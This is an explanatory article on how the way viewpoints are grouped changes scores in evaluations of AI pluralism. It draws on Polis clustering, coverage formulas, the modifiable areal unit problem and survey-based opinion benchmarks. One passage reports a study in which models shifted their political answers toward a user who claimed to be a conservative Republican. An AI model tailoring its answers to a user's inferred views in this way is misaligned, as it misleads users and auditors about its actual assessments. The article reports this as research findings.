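# Who draws the boundaries between viewpoints when measuring AI pluralism

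## What it means for an AI answer to represent diverse viewpoints

Pluralistic alignment is a field of research on how AI systems such as chatbots should handle questions on which people disagree. Developers usually train a chatbot on human ratings of its answers, which pulls the model towards what the average rater prefers. Researchers in this field want to preserve the disagreement and have built tests that score how well a model represents people with different views. Most of these tests use a partition, which divides people or opinions into groups and counts each group as one viewpoint.

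An AI answer can be scored on how well it represents diverse viewpoints only after someone has listed those viewpoints, and the score depends on the list. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of research up to October 2026, uses the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. It gives three positions: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, and keep current access. If a chatbot presented only the cases for expanding broadly and for keeping current access, its answer would leave out the people who want exemptions. A researcher whose list had only "expand" and "don't expand" would find that the same answer represents everyone. A researcher who separated exemptions for disabled residents from exemptions for delivery vans would find two of four views missing.

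### Three kinds of pluralism

People also mean different things by "represent". *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) introduced the terms now in use.

Overton pluralism is the aim of covering all the reasonable viewpoints on a question in one answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", political scientists' term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues write W(x) for the set of reasonable answers to a question x, and they call a model M Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x), meaning that it gives every answer in the set and no others. An answer counts as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Developers may rule out further answers, for instance on safety grounds.

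To test for Overton pluralism, an evaluator needs the full list of reasonable viewpoints. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that this list is hard to get right, and that a bad one can produce false balance, where a fringe view gets the same weight as a well-supported one. They outline one possible procedure, which is to survey a population, cluster the answers by meaning, then poll people on which answers are reasonable and drop those below some minimum level of support. If the minimum is 10%, a view with 8% support is dropped, and a model can omit it without lowering its score.

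Steerable pluralism is the aim that a model should faithfully adopt a stated perspective when asked. In the streets example, the user might tell the chatbot to put access for people with limited mobility first, and the evaluator would check whether the answer follows that priority. The evaluator needs a list of perspectives the model should be able to adopt and some evidence of what each one involves. Wu and Bodhwani stress the need for this evidence because a model that changes its answer when given a group label may only be reproducing a stereotype of the group. Sorensen and colleagues note that broad labels make this worse because they hide differences among the people they cover. Someone also has to decide which perspectives to leave off the list, and hate speech is the obvious candidate.

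Under distributional pluralism, a model should give each answer as often as people in a stated population do. If 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change (Wu and Bodhwani's invented figures), a model asked the question many times should favour each position in about those proportions. The evaluator needs a population, a set of answer categories and the share of people in each. For a general-purpose product like ChatGPT, it isn't clear which population to use, and for many open-ended questions nobody has collected the shares. A model that matches the shares will also repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, unless the developer limits its answers to a range of reasonable ones.

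A chatbot can meet one of these aims and fail another. For example, one that always gives the same answer covering all three positions would fully satisfy Overton pluralism but never produce the 50/30/20 split.

### The coverage formula

The usual way to put a number on Overton pluralism is coverage, the share of viewpoints in a partition that an answer represents:

coverage = viewpoints represented ÷ viewpoints in the partition

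*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) bases its benchmark on this fraction. The same chatbot answer about car-free streets scores 2/3 with the original three positions, 2/2 with the list that has only "expand" and "don't expand", and 2/4 with the list that splits the exemptions.

Coverage treats every viewpoint as equal, however few people hold it. Weighted coverage counts each viewpoint in proportion to the number of people who hold it, so with the invented shares the same answer scores 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Wu and Bodhwani point out that under equal weighting, splitting one perspective in two can raise its influence even though no one's opinion has changed. Weighting by headcount fixes this problem in the streets example, because dividing the 30% who want exemptions into two smaller groups leaves the score at 0.7. But merging viewpoints can still change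 the score. If the evaluator merges those 30% into "expand", the weighted score rises to 1.0, and the people who wanted exemptions count as represented by an answer that never mentions exemptions.

A model could also raise its coverage by listing as many positions as possible. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with validity, the share of viewpoints in the answer that real people support. An answer with all three positions on car-free streets, plus two that nobody holds, would have a coverage of 1 and a validity of 3/5.

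Both fractions depend on a reference set, so Wu and Bodhwani argue that anyone who claims pluralism must state "whose preferences define success". They distinguish three possible references: a whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup such as an age band. A national average and an estimate for one age band are different targets even when they come from the same survey. For Overton pluralism, they add, the target also depends on who proposed the viewpoints, who judged them defensible, and how the researchers handled disagreements among those judges.

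Of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani reviewed, only 29 specified both a kind of pluralism and a group of real people to measure it against. Four of those 29 dealt with Overton pluralism, and all four used a whole population as the reference group. None examined which views count as reasonable within a particular country or subgroup. These counts come from one literature search, so they are at best a rough guide to the field.

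### Three sources of a partition

The groups can be defined in three ways. In a researcher-defined partition, the evaluator fixes the groups or answer options in advance, for example by party, country or age band. In an algorithm-defined partition, software computes the groups or axes from data such as votes, ratings or text. In a participant-defined partition, the people concerned decide where the boundaries run or which group they belong to. In the car-free streets example, a researcher might compare car owners with everyone else, software might group residents who voted alike on a set of proposals, or the residents might sort themselves into groups.

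When researchers define the groups, everyone can see what the evaluator is comparing. But a label like "car owner" doesn't explain why an owner holds a view, and owners may disagree with each other as much as with anyone else. Computed groups can capture divisions that don't match any demographic label. But according to Wu and Bodhwani, a pattern that predicts people's answers well may not correspond to any stable value or community.

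### How software computes groups and axes

Most of the computed groups in this field start from a vote matrix, a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the version behind Polis, an open-source platform on which participants vote on one another's short statements. It records an agreement as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Most people see only some of the statements. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, collected the votes from 119 Polis conversations, and the median one had 128 statements but only about 33 votes per participant. Polis fills each gap with the average of the votes that the statement did receive. If a proposal received two votes for and one against, everybody who never saw it gets 0.33. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*,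 objects on democratic grounds that this attributes to people attitudes they never expressed.

With 128 statements, each person is a point in a space of 128 dimensions, which can't be drawn. Principal component analysis reduces those dimensions to a few, and Polis uses two. The method picks the flat surface with the smallest sum of squared distances to the points, and places each person at the nearest spot on it. On the resulting map, people who vote alike tend to be near each other. The axes have no labels, and differences that don't fit on two axes are lost. Grossi adds that the method was not meant for yes-or-no data.

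K-means clustering then divides the map into groups. The analyst chooses a number of groups, k, and the algorithm places k centres, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its people, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The goal is to minimise the total squared distance between people and their centres. Because this is a total, it can be low even when a few people are far from the centre of the group that is supposed to represent them, which is another of Grossi's objections. K-means also returns three groups whenever the analyst sets k to three, even if the people are spread evenly with no gaps between groups.

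A common way to choose k, the number of groups, is the silhouette score, which measures on a scale from −1 to 1 how much closer people are to their own group than to the nearest other one. For each person, let a be the average distance to the others in their own group and b the average distance to the people in the nearest other group. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. Someone with a = 2 and b = 5 gets 0.6, someone on the border between two groups gets about 0, and someone who would fit better in the other group gets a negative score. The analyst averages the scores for each value of k and compares the averages. According to *Metric geometry for ranking-based voting* (2026), if the best division into three groups scores higher than the best division into two, that signals, in principle, that three groups describe the voters better. The comparison has to start at two because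 the score can't be calculated without a second group. The method will therefore divide even a public that mostly agrees into at least two groups, unless the analyst adds another check.

Latent factors avoid groups altogether. A latent factor is a position on an unlabelled axis, which an algorithm infers from how someone rates things. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, used one for the Twitter programme that later became Community Notes, where users rate notes that other users attach to misleading posts. Their model predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

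μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

The first term is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, i_u is how lenient this rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is after accounting for the other terms. The last term multiplies the rater's position by the note's position, so the predicted rating goes up if both are on the same side of zero and down if they are on opposite sides. The algorithm searches for the positions that best reproduce the ratings people gave, and nobody specifies what either end of the axis stands for. Wojcik and colleagues present the continuous scale as a way to avoid the extra assumptions of clustering, but they still have to assume that whatever divides the raters fits on the axes they allow.

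### The decisions inside a boundary

Drawing the boundaries between viewpoints involves at least six decisions: whom to sample, who writes the items that people respond to, what counts as similar, how many groups to allow, who goes into which group, and who names the groups.

Sampling comes first, because a view that no participant holds can't form a group. In a Polis consultation, the convener does much of the sampling. This is the organisation that sets up the consultation, writes its first statements and moderates it. Gelauff observes that conveners effectively decide who hears about the conversation. In a survey, the problem is more often sample size, since an estimate by age, gender and religion together may rest on a handful of respondents.

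Participants can only disagree about the statements they are shown. Across Gelauff's 119 conversations, conveners had written a median of 23 statements before anyone else voted. In 59 of the 115 conversations with a known moderation policy, participants saw each other's statements only after the convener had approved them. Wu and Bodhwani make a similar point about the ratings developers use to train models: people can't choose a viewpoint nobody offered them, so a dataset can have a narrow range of opinions even when its participants are very diverse.

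Whether two people count as having similar viewpoints depends on what is compared. Two residents might both vote against car-free streets, one out of concern for a shop's income and the other for a parent who uses a wheelchair. Software that compares votes would group them together, but software that compares the meaning of what they wrote might separate them. Grouping people by occupation would also separate them, but for reasons unrelated to streets.

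The number of opinion groups that Polis reports depends partly on its settings. It always reports between two and five, using the silhouette score to choose within that range, and it starts each new calculation from the result of the previous one. Gelauff recomputed the number from the final votes alone, with the same permitted range, and got the reported number in only 70 of 112 conversations. Gelauff doesn't argue that the recomputed numbers are better. But a report that a public "has two opinion groups" seems to depend on the software's earlier calculations as well as on what people thought. The Computational Democracy Project says in *Opinion Groups*, part of its Polis documentation, that there is no one "right way" to detect such groups.

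Survey respondents usually place themselves in a group by ticking a box for their party or age. K-means clustering groups people by how close their responses are, so people don't choose their own group. Polis generally drops participants who cast fewer than seven votes, so those who leave early are not included in any opinion group.

The software identifies each group only by a number and a set of votes, so somebody has to read the statements its members agreed with and name it, for example "the pro-car group". Wu and Bodhwani want researchers to check such labels with people before relying on them, because a clear numerical separation between groups doesn't show what divides them. Otherwise, a chatbot could be scored on how well it represents "the pro-car group" when the people in it mostly care about wheelchair access.

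Different people can make each of these decisions, and real methods nearly always mix the sources. In the benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, for instance, researchers picked the questions and a sample of Americans, and the participants wrote statements and voted on them. K-means and the silhouette score then determined the number of groups and who belonged to each, so the partition is algorithm-defined, even though the participants supplied most of the material. The paper presents the clusters as a reflection of how participants see each other's views, with no external algorithm imposing them, which is fair only as far as the votes go.

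## How scores change when the same people are grouped differently

Suppose an evaluator asks 100 people whether they want more car-free streets, and why. Thirty want them for clean air (P1), and thirty want them with exemptions for disabled people (P2). Twenty oppose them to protect local shops (C1), and twenty oppose them because the city never consulted residents (C2). Everyone reads two chatbot answers and rates from 1 to 5 how well each one represents their view. Answer A argues for car-free streets with exemptions for disabled people. Everyone in P1 and P2 rates it 5, and everyone in C1 and C2 rates it 2. Answer B is about local shops and the lack of consultation, and its ratings are the reverse. An answer covers a group if the group's mean rating is at least 4, the cut-off that Poole-Dayan and colleagues use in their benchmark.

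If the evaluator counts all the opponents as one group, C, there are three viewpoints, of which A covers two and B covers one. If the evaluator instead merges the supporters into one group, P, and keeps the two kinds of opponent apart, B covers two and A covers one, even though the people and their ratings are the same.

| Groups | Coverage of A | Coverage of B | Weighted coverage of A | Weighted coverage of B |
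|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, P2, C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| P, C1, C2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| P, C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| P1, P2, C1, C2 | 2/4 | 2/4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The order reverses only for the two lists that mix levels of detail, giving reasons for one side and only a conclusion for the other. An evaluator could produce such a list by accident. Someone who knows the debate about disabled access will notice two kinds of supporter and may see the opponents as one group. Using the same level of detail for both sides would avoid the problem here, but with open-ended opinions it's often unclear what counts as the same level.

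Under unweighted coverage, an answer that covers k of n groups scores k/n. If the evaluator splits a covered group into two that the answer still covers, the score rises to (k + 1)/(n + 1), unless it was already 1. Splitting an uncovered group into two uncovered ones lowers the score to k/(n + 1), unless it was already 0. Merging groups has the opposite effects. An evaluator who wanted a particular answer to win could therefore keep subdividing the people who like it.

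### Why weighting by headcount doesn't settle it

Weighted coverage gives A 0.6 and B 0.4 in every row of the table, so regrouping doesn't change either score here. This is because P1 and P2 are always on the same side of the cut-off, and so are C1 and C2. The mean of a merged group lies between the means of its parts, so if both parts are above 4, or both are below it, the merged group will be too.

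A third answer, D, argues for clean air and mentions exemptions only in passing. P1 rates it 5, P2 rates it 3, and both groups of opponents rate it 1. When P1 and P2 are separate, D covers only P1 and has a weighted coverage of 0.3. When the evaluator merges them, P1's higher ratings bring the combined mean to (30 × 5 + 30 × 3) ÷ 60 = 4, so the 30 people in P2 also count as represented and the weighted coverage doubles to 0.6.

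D's merged score is also fragile. If one person in P1 gave D a 4 instead of a 5, the merged mean would drop to 3.98 and the weighted coverage would fall from 0.6 to 0. The cut-off can also change whether merging raises or lowers D's score. With a cut-off of 4.5, merging the supporters lowers it from 0.3 to 0. With a cut-off of 3, D scores 0.6 whether they are split or merged.

Scores also depend on the test for whether a group is covered. Poole-Dayan and colleagues formally define a viewpoint as covered if a majority of the people who hold it feel represented, but their benchmark checks the group's mean rating. If "feeling represented" means giving a rating of 4 or 5, D fails to cover the merged supporters, because 30 out of 60 is not a majority. Merging then cuts D's score from 0.3 to 0, whereas it doubled the score under the mean-rating test.

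An evaluator could drop the cut-off and average the group means, weighted by headcount. For D that gives 2.8 under every grouping, because the weighted average equals the average rating of the 100 people. But an answer that everyone rates 3 would then score higher than D, even though no one feels well represented by it.

Choosing weights also means choosing whom the score should protect. A gets 0.6 although it does little for forty people. Wu and Bodhwani accept that headcounts suit an estimate of how common each view is, while a concern for minorities may call for equal weights or for reporting the worst-served group. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, DeepSeek R1 ranked second of eight models with equal weights and seventh with headcount weights, though most gaps between models were within the margin of error.

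### Errors that cancel out

Grouping also matters for distributional pluralism, which aims to match how often people give each answer. Wu and Bodhwani construct an example with two groups of equal size. In one group, 80% of people choose option A, and in the other, 20% do. A model asked to answer for each group reverses these figures, giving 20% for the first and 80% for the second.

The error here is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the human and model shares. Within each group it is ½(|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) = 0.6. But across everyone, option A makes up half of the human answers and half of the model's, so the aggregate error is 0. If the groups were people with and without cars, a city that checked only the total would conclude that the model matched its residents perfectly.

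When groups are merged, the aggregate error can never be larger than the average of the group errors, provided that both use the same group weights. It can be smaller, because overestimates in one group can cancel underestimates in another, so merging can hide this kind of error. Coverage scores, by contrast, can rise or fall when groups are merged, as the car-free streets example showed.

Two recent studies looked for such hidden errors. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) presents a method that predicts a country's answers by generating answers for demographic groups and combining them. Its error, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence (another distance between distributions, with 0 for a perfect match), was 0.21 for whole countries and 0.27 for subgroups matched on age, gender, education, religion and ethnicity. Some of the increase may come from errors that cancel out at the country level,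 and some from the small number of respondents in each subgroup. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) tested a language model trained to simulate survey respondents. Agreement between simulated and real answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.85 overall but 0.69 for the oldest respondents and 0.40 for conservatives. The paper calls these gaps only "suggestive" because the small groups have wide margins of error.

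### The same problem in geography

Geographers call their version of this the modifiable areal unit problem. The "areal units" are the counties, census tracts or postcodes for which agencies report data, and they are modifiable because whoever drew the lines could have drawn them elsewhere. Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, traces the discovery to a 1934 paper by Gehlke and Biehl on correlations in census data, and the name to Openshaw and Taylor's *A Million or so Correlation Coefficients* (1979). Openshaw's experiments used the 99 counties of Iowa, where the share of older residents had a correlation of about 0.35 with the Republican vote. Merging the counties into larger zones in thousands of ways produced a wide range of correlations from the same data. Altaweel, in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem and GIS*, quotes Openshaw's 1984 complaint that such units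 are "arbitrary, modifiable, and subject to the whims and fancies" of the people who draw them.

Wong distinguishes the scale effect, which comes from using larger or smaller units, from the zoning effect, which comes from moving the boundaries while keeping the number of units roughly constant. In Washington, D.C., 69% of residents were non-white in the 2000 census. If each area counts equally, the average is 72% across the city's 188 census tracts and 56% across its 27 zip codes. Weighting each area by population would bring both figures back to 69%, just as headcounts gave A the same 0.6 every time. But weighting isn't a general remedy, because the choice of units also changes the relationships between variables. The correlation between the number of white residents and the number of elderly residents was 0.32 across tracts and 0.28 across the smaller block groups.

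Splitting P and C into four groups is a change of scale. For a zoning effect, suppose everyone in P1 and C1 is over 50 and everyone in P2 and C2 is younger. If the evaluator groups people by age, there are still two groups, but A's mean rating is now (30 × 5 + 20 × 2) ÷ 50 = 3.8 in both, so A covers neither and its weighted coverage falls from 0.6 to 0. B's mean is 3.2 in both groups, so it also scores 0.

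Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, show that grouping the same people into different regions can overturn published conclusions. They reanalysed a study that linked support for Brexit to regional economic hardship and immigration, replacing its small statistical regions with the larger ones that other researchers often use. In some models, the measure of hardship no longer had a statistically significant link to support for Brexit, and more immigrant arrivals were associated with lower support. In one set of their simulations, a relationship was statistically significant on one map but not the other for nearly a third of the pairs of maps.

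The comparison with geography has limits. According to the Geographical Referencing Learning Resources, a set of teaching materials, area boundaries usually have no meaningful relation to the variable being studied. Opinion groups computed from votes do have such a relation, which should reduce the effect of merging, since Wong notes that merging identical units changes nothing. But P1 and P2 could vote the same way on car-free streets and still rate D differently, so similar votes don't guarantee that merging is harmless.

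Geographers also disagree about how serious the problem is. According to Wong, some scholars don't consider it a problem at all, because different scales reflect different processes. That seems at least partly right for viewpoints, because whether an answer covers both conclusions is a separate question from whether it covers every reason. Holt, Steel and Tranmer, in *Area homogeneity and the Modifiable Areal Unit Problem*, argue that the inconsistencies arise because statistical models leave out the effects of the areas themselves. A model that includes those effects can explain why the results change with scale. For answer D, an evaluator who recorded only "for" or "against" wouldn't know that some supporters care about exemptions.

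### When finer groups are better and when they add noise

The best argument for finer groups is that coarse ones can hide serious failures. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. In a population split evenly by race and gender, it accepts half of each race and half of each gender. It therefore looks fair by race and by gender, but it rejects every black woman and every white man.

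Checking the finest groups guards against this. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) notes that fairness across every combination of attributes guarantees fairness for each attribute alone, but not the reverse. The same is true of coverage by mean rating. An answer that covers both P1 and P2 must also cover P, but D covers P without covering P2. Finer groups can also reveal a lack of depth. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), one model's book reviews covered 98% of the topics human reviewers raised, but all the models covered considerably fewer of the perspectives on those topics.

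This can't justify splitting groups without limit. Kearns and colleagues point out that if "the people it got wrong" counts as a group, anyone can accuse an imperfect classifier of being unfair to that group. Likewise, an evaluator could put everyone who disliked an answer into one group and claim that the answer fails to cover it. A group's ratings are useful evidence only if the evaluator can define the group without looking at how people rated the answer being tested.

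Small groups also produce differences by chance. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the variance measured between groups is, on average,

true variance between groups + average squared standard error of the group estimates

The second term is positive even if the groups don't differ at all. In one of their simulations, 5,000 people form 100 groups of 50, and a model is right 80% of the time for every group. Each group's measured accuracy has a standard error of about 5.7 percentage points, so about a fifth of the groups will appear to be below 74% or above 86%. With five groups of 1,000, the standard error would be about 1.3 points.

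Lum and colleagues correct for this by subtracting an estimate of the second term, and they make a further correction when they resample the data to calculate margins of error. They tried it on a classifier that predicts income from US census records. The uncorrected method showed clear differences between racial groups, and between age groups, in the share of high earners that the classifier identified. After the correction, they could no longer rule out that the true differences were zero.

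A cut-off makes small samples riskier still. Suppose the cut-off is 4, and 60% of the people who hold some view would rate an answer 5 while the rest would rate it 3. The true mean is 4.2, so the answer should count as covering them. But the mean will fall below 4 in about 32% of random samples of five such people, compared with about 6% of samples of fifty.

Wu and Bodhwani therefore want researchers to report how many people are in each group, compare estimates for broad and narrow groups on the same questions, and include questions on which the groups are known to agree. Any differences a model produces on those questions are errors. For very small groups, researchers can use data from larger ones by pulling each estimate towards a shared average, as long as they state their assumptions.

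None of these checks can pick the right partition by itself. Lee and colleagues warn that smaller units aren't automatically more valid, and they want researchers to justify their units by theory before using statistical checks. In the streets example, the reason to separate P1 from P2 would be that a city has to decide whether to grant exemptions, so an answer that omits them leaves out something residents need to know. If several partitions remain plausible, Wong advises repeating the analysis with each and reporting the range. For both A and B the range is 1/3 to 2/3, so nobody could rank them on unweighted coverage. Lee and colleagues add that a result that holds under one alternative grouping is good evidence only if there were few plausible alternatives.

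## Groups chosen by researchers: demographics, countries and political sides

Most evaluators use a grouping that already exists rather than searching for the best one. Examples are the age bands in a national survey, the countries in an international one, and the two main parties in a country's politics. These groupings are researcher-defined partitions.

### From a survey to a score

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, set out a method that much later work follows. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and sorted the respondents into 60 groups by age, party, religion, income and other attributes. With the resulting dataset, OpinionQA, an evaluator can calculate how closely a model's answers match those of each group:

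1. For each question, find the share of the group that chose each answer, using the survey's weights to correct for people it reached too rarely.
2. Give the model the same question and record the probability it assigns to each answer.
3. Measure the distance between the two sets of shares.
4. Convert the distance to a score from 0 to 1, and average the scores over all the questions.

One question is how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. In the paper's illustration, an OpenAI model told to answer as a Democrat puts about 55% of its probability on "a great deal", 45% on "a fair amount", and almost none on "not too much" or "not at all". A hypothetical group of people might split 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% across the same four answers.

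Santurkar and colleagues use the 1-Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the list of answers, to turn one distribution into the other. It equals the sum of the gaps between the running totals:

|0.55 − 0.60| + |1.00 − 0.80| + |1.00 − 0.90| = 0.35

With N answers, the largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score is

1 − distance ÷ (N − 1) = 1 − 0.35 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.88

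This distance accounts for the order of the answers. If everyone in a group says "a great deal", a model whose answer is always "a fair amount" scores 2/3 and one whose answer is always "not at all" scores 0. Under total variation distance, the two models would be equally wrong.

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models, all now obsolete. Each of the 60 groups was closer in its views to the American public as a whole than any model was. Models trained only on internet text were closest to moderates and people on lower incomes, while OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closest to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. All nine poorly represented the views of people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers.

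The closest group also depended on the topic. Two of OpenAI's models were closest to liberals overall but to conservatives on religion, so calling them liberal would be only partly accurate. The researchers call OpinionQA a probe and warn against treating it as a benchmark to optimise, because a model that perfectly matched the public would also reproduce the public's biases.

Step 2 is the weakest part of the method because a model's answers can depend on the order of the options. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such tests, cites work in which models' answers to political surveys became statistically random after researchers corrected for option position. A model that favours option A regardless of its content may look close to one group by accident. Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the options and report that their results held, so the problem may not affect every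 model or survey equally.

### One distribution per country

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues applied the same approach to countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey, an academic study of beliefs across the world. They tested one Anthropic model and found that its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

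The model's answers also varied much less than people's. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose it.

Durmus and colleagues measure similarity with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the answers. If everyone in a country says "agree strongly", a model that always says "agree" is as far away as one that always says "disagree strongly". Two evaluators with the same groups and survey could therefore rank models differently if they use different distance measures.

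When the researchers asked how someone from Russia would respond, the model's answers overall became most similar to those of Russians. But it called sex between unmarried adults "morally unacceptable" 73.9% of the time, compared with about 31% of Russians. An average over many questions can hide a stereotype like this.

Grouping by country also loses information about the people within each country. The data show that 41.2% of Americans chose the economy, but not which Americans did. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that their country averages leave out variation within countries and describe the averages as a necessary simplification.

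### Two political sides

Tests of political bias often use an even coarser division, into only left and right. For Model Slant, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to judge the partisan slant of chatbot answers instead of giving chatbots a questionnaire. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. Participants then compared anonymised answers in pairs. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgments from 10,007 people.

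On 18 of the 30 questions, participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, so the result is hard to dismiss as one party's complaint. Participants, particularly Republicans, perceived less slant when the models were instructed to be neutral.

But a scale from Democratic to Republican has no place for a third position, such as the exemptions in the car-free streets example. An answer that omits such a position or avoids the question might still look perfectly balanced. Low slant is therefore not the same as high coverage, even if the two turn out to be correlated across models.

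The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI also published tests in 2025 that vary the political slant of a request and compare the answers. A tester might ask for one essay in favour of a policy and another against it, then check whether both are equally good. This can reveal unequal treatment of the two sides, but the developer decides what the sides are.

If a model judges the content, its errors also matter. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content.

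Researchers also have no agreed midpoint to measure from. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that political neutrality has no clear definition, so political bias can't have one. Hall points out in *AI's Political Architecture* that the Trump administration wants AI to be "free from ideological bias" but hasn't explained how to define or measure that.

Three studies from 2026 show how much the measured side depends on the test:

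- *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave six models three different tests. All six leaned left on all three, but their answers shifted considerably when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. The default result may therefore partly reflect whom a model takes the user to be.
- *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that a model's position on a political map can move with the wording, language and format of the questions. Larger models still usually landed on the left-libertarian side under the standard conditions.
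- *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared 66 models with Swiss parties, using a questionnaire that candidates also answer. This allows more than two sides, but the researchers still had to decide whether to compare a model with a party's average answer or with its individual politicians. Their choice changed the agreement levels by 3 to 8 percentage points, though not the left-to-right pattern.

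The reason for the gap in the Swiss study is easy to see with squared differences, which its main measure uses:

average squared distance to the members = squared distance to the party's average + variance among the members

If half of a party's politicians answer 0 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the other half answer 100, the party's average is 50. A model that answers 50 matches that average but is 50 points away from every politician in the party.

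### Fixed lists of values

Evaluators can also use a list of values, fixed in advance, to divide viewpoints and check how many of those values an answer mentions. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) does this with Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset that pairs situations, such as taking down the website 4chan, with relevant values. Software checks which of the listed values appear in a model's answer, and the score is the percentage it finds, with every value counted equally.

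GPT-4 generated the values in the dataset, and *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) reports a study of whose values the dataset represents. As with any unweighted coverage score, values missing from the list don't count, and rare values count as much as common ones.

The paper's main contribution is a system for raising this score. It combines a large model with six small "community" models, which the researchers trained on left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media. Each small model comments on the user's question, and the large model summarises the comments. The system increased coverage of the listed values by 68.5% on average.

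The researchers' choice of communities seems to have affected who benefited. They tested whether the system could give a demographic group's most common answer in OpinionQA, and accuracy improved by 12.8% for political parties, compared with an average of 8.9% across eight attributes. The test doesn't measure minority views within groups, because only the most common answer counts as correct, even if a group splits 51 to 49. The researchers suggest adding models for other communities, but someone first has to notice that a community is missing.

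Wu and Bodhwani cite VITAL, a benchmark of health questions, as another project that combines several kinds of pluralism.

### Training a model on one group's ratings

Preset groups can affect a model's behavior as well as its scores. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to gender-related prompts. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, producing 27,375 ratings.

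Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe differences in the odds of a higher rating rather than points on the five-point scale.

The researchers then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group and repeated this with seven base models. GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on white and Black participants' ratings was similar, at 0.046. The groups who saw more emotional awareness produced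 models with less of it, possibly because raters who are already satisfied with an answer leave less for training to correct.

How the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect than whose ratings they used. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, but training on the majority's rating of each answer reduced it by only 0.158. That difference of 0.084 is more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. Part of the difference may come from the amount of data, since a majority vote turns several ratings into one.

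Even people in the same group often disagreed about the same answer. For toxicity, agreement within groups was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A model trained on "conservative ratings" therefore learns from ratings that often conflict.

### Matching each answer but not how they fit together

The methods described so far compare one question at a time. If half of a city's residents support car-free streets and half support higher parking charges, a model could match both figures without capturing whether these are the same people or opposite halves of the city.

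Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested for this with 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. They compared two ways of making a small language model answer as a member of a group. They either described the group in the prompt or used OpinionGPT, which has a separate version for each group, trained on Reddit forums such as r/AskAGerman.

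On single questions, OpinionGPT was closer than prompting to the real answers for eight of the ten groups. The researchers then calculated how strongly the groups' average answers to each pair of questions rose and fell together, and compared this pattern in the survey and in the models. Prompting matched the survey slightly better, with a correlation of 0.63 compared with 0.59 for OpinionGPT. When the researchers combined the questions into 12 broad topics, OpinionGPT matched it better, with 0.45 compared with 0.36 for prompting. The patterns from two random halves of the human respondents had a correlation above 0.99 in both cases.

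Both methods improved the answers to single questions but missed much of how people's opinions relate to each other. The study used only one small model, so larger ones may do better.

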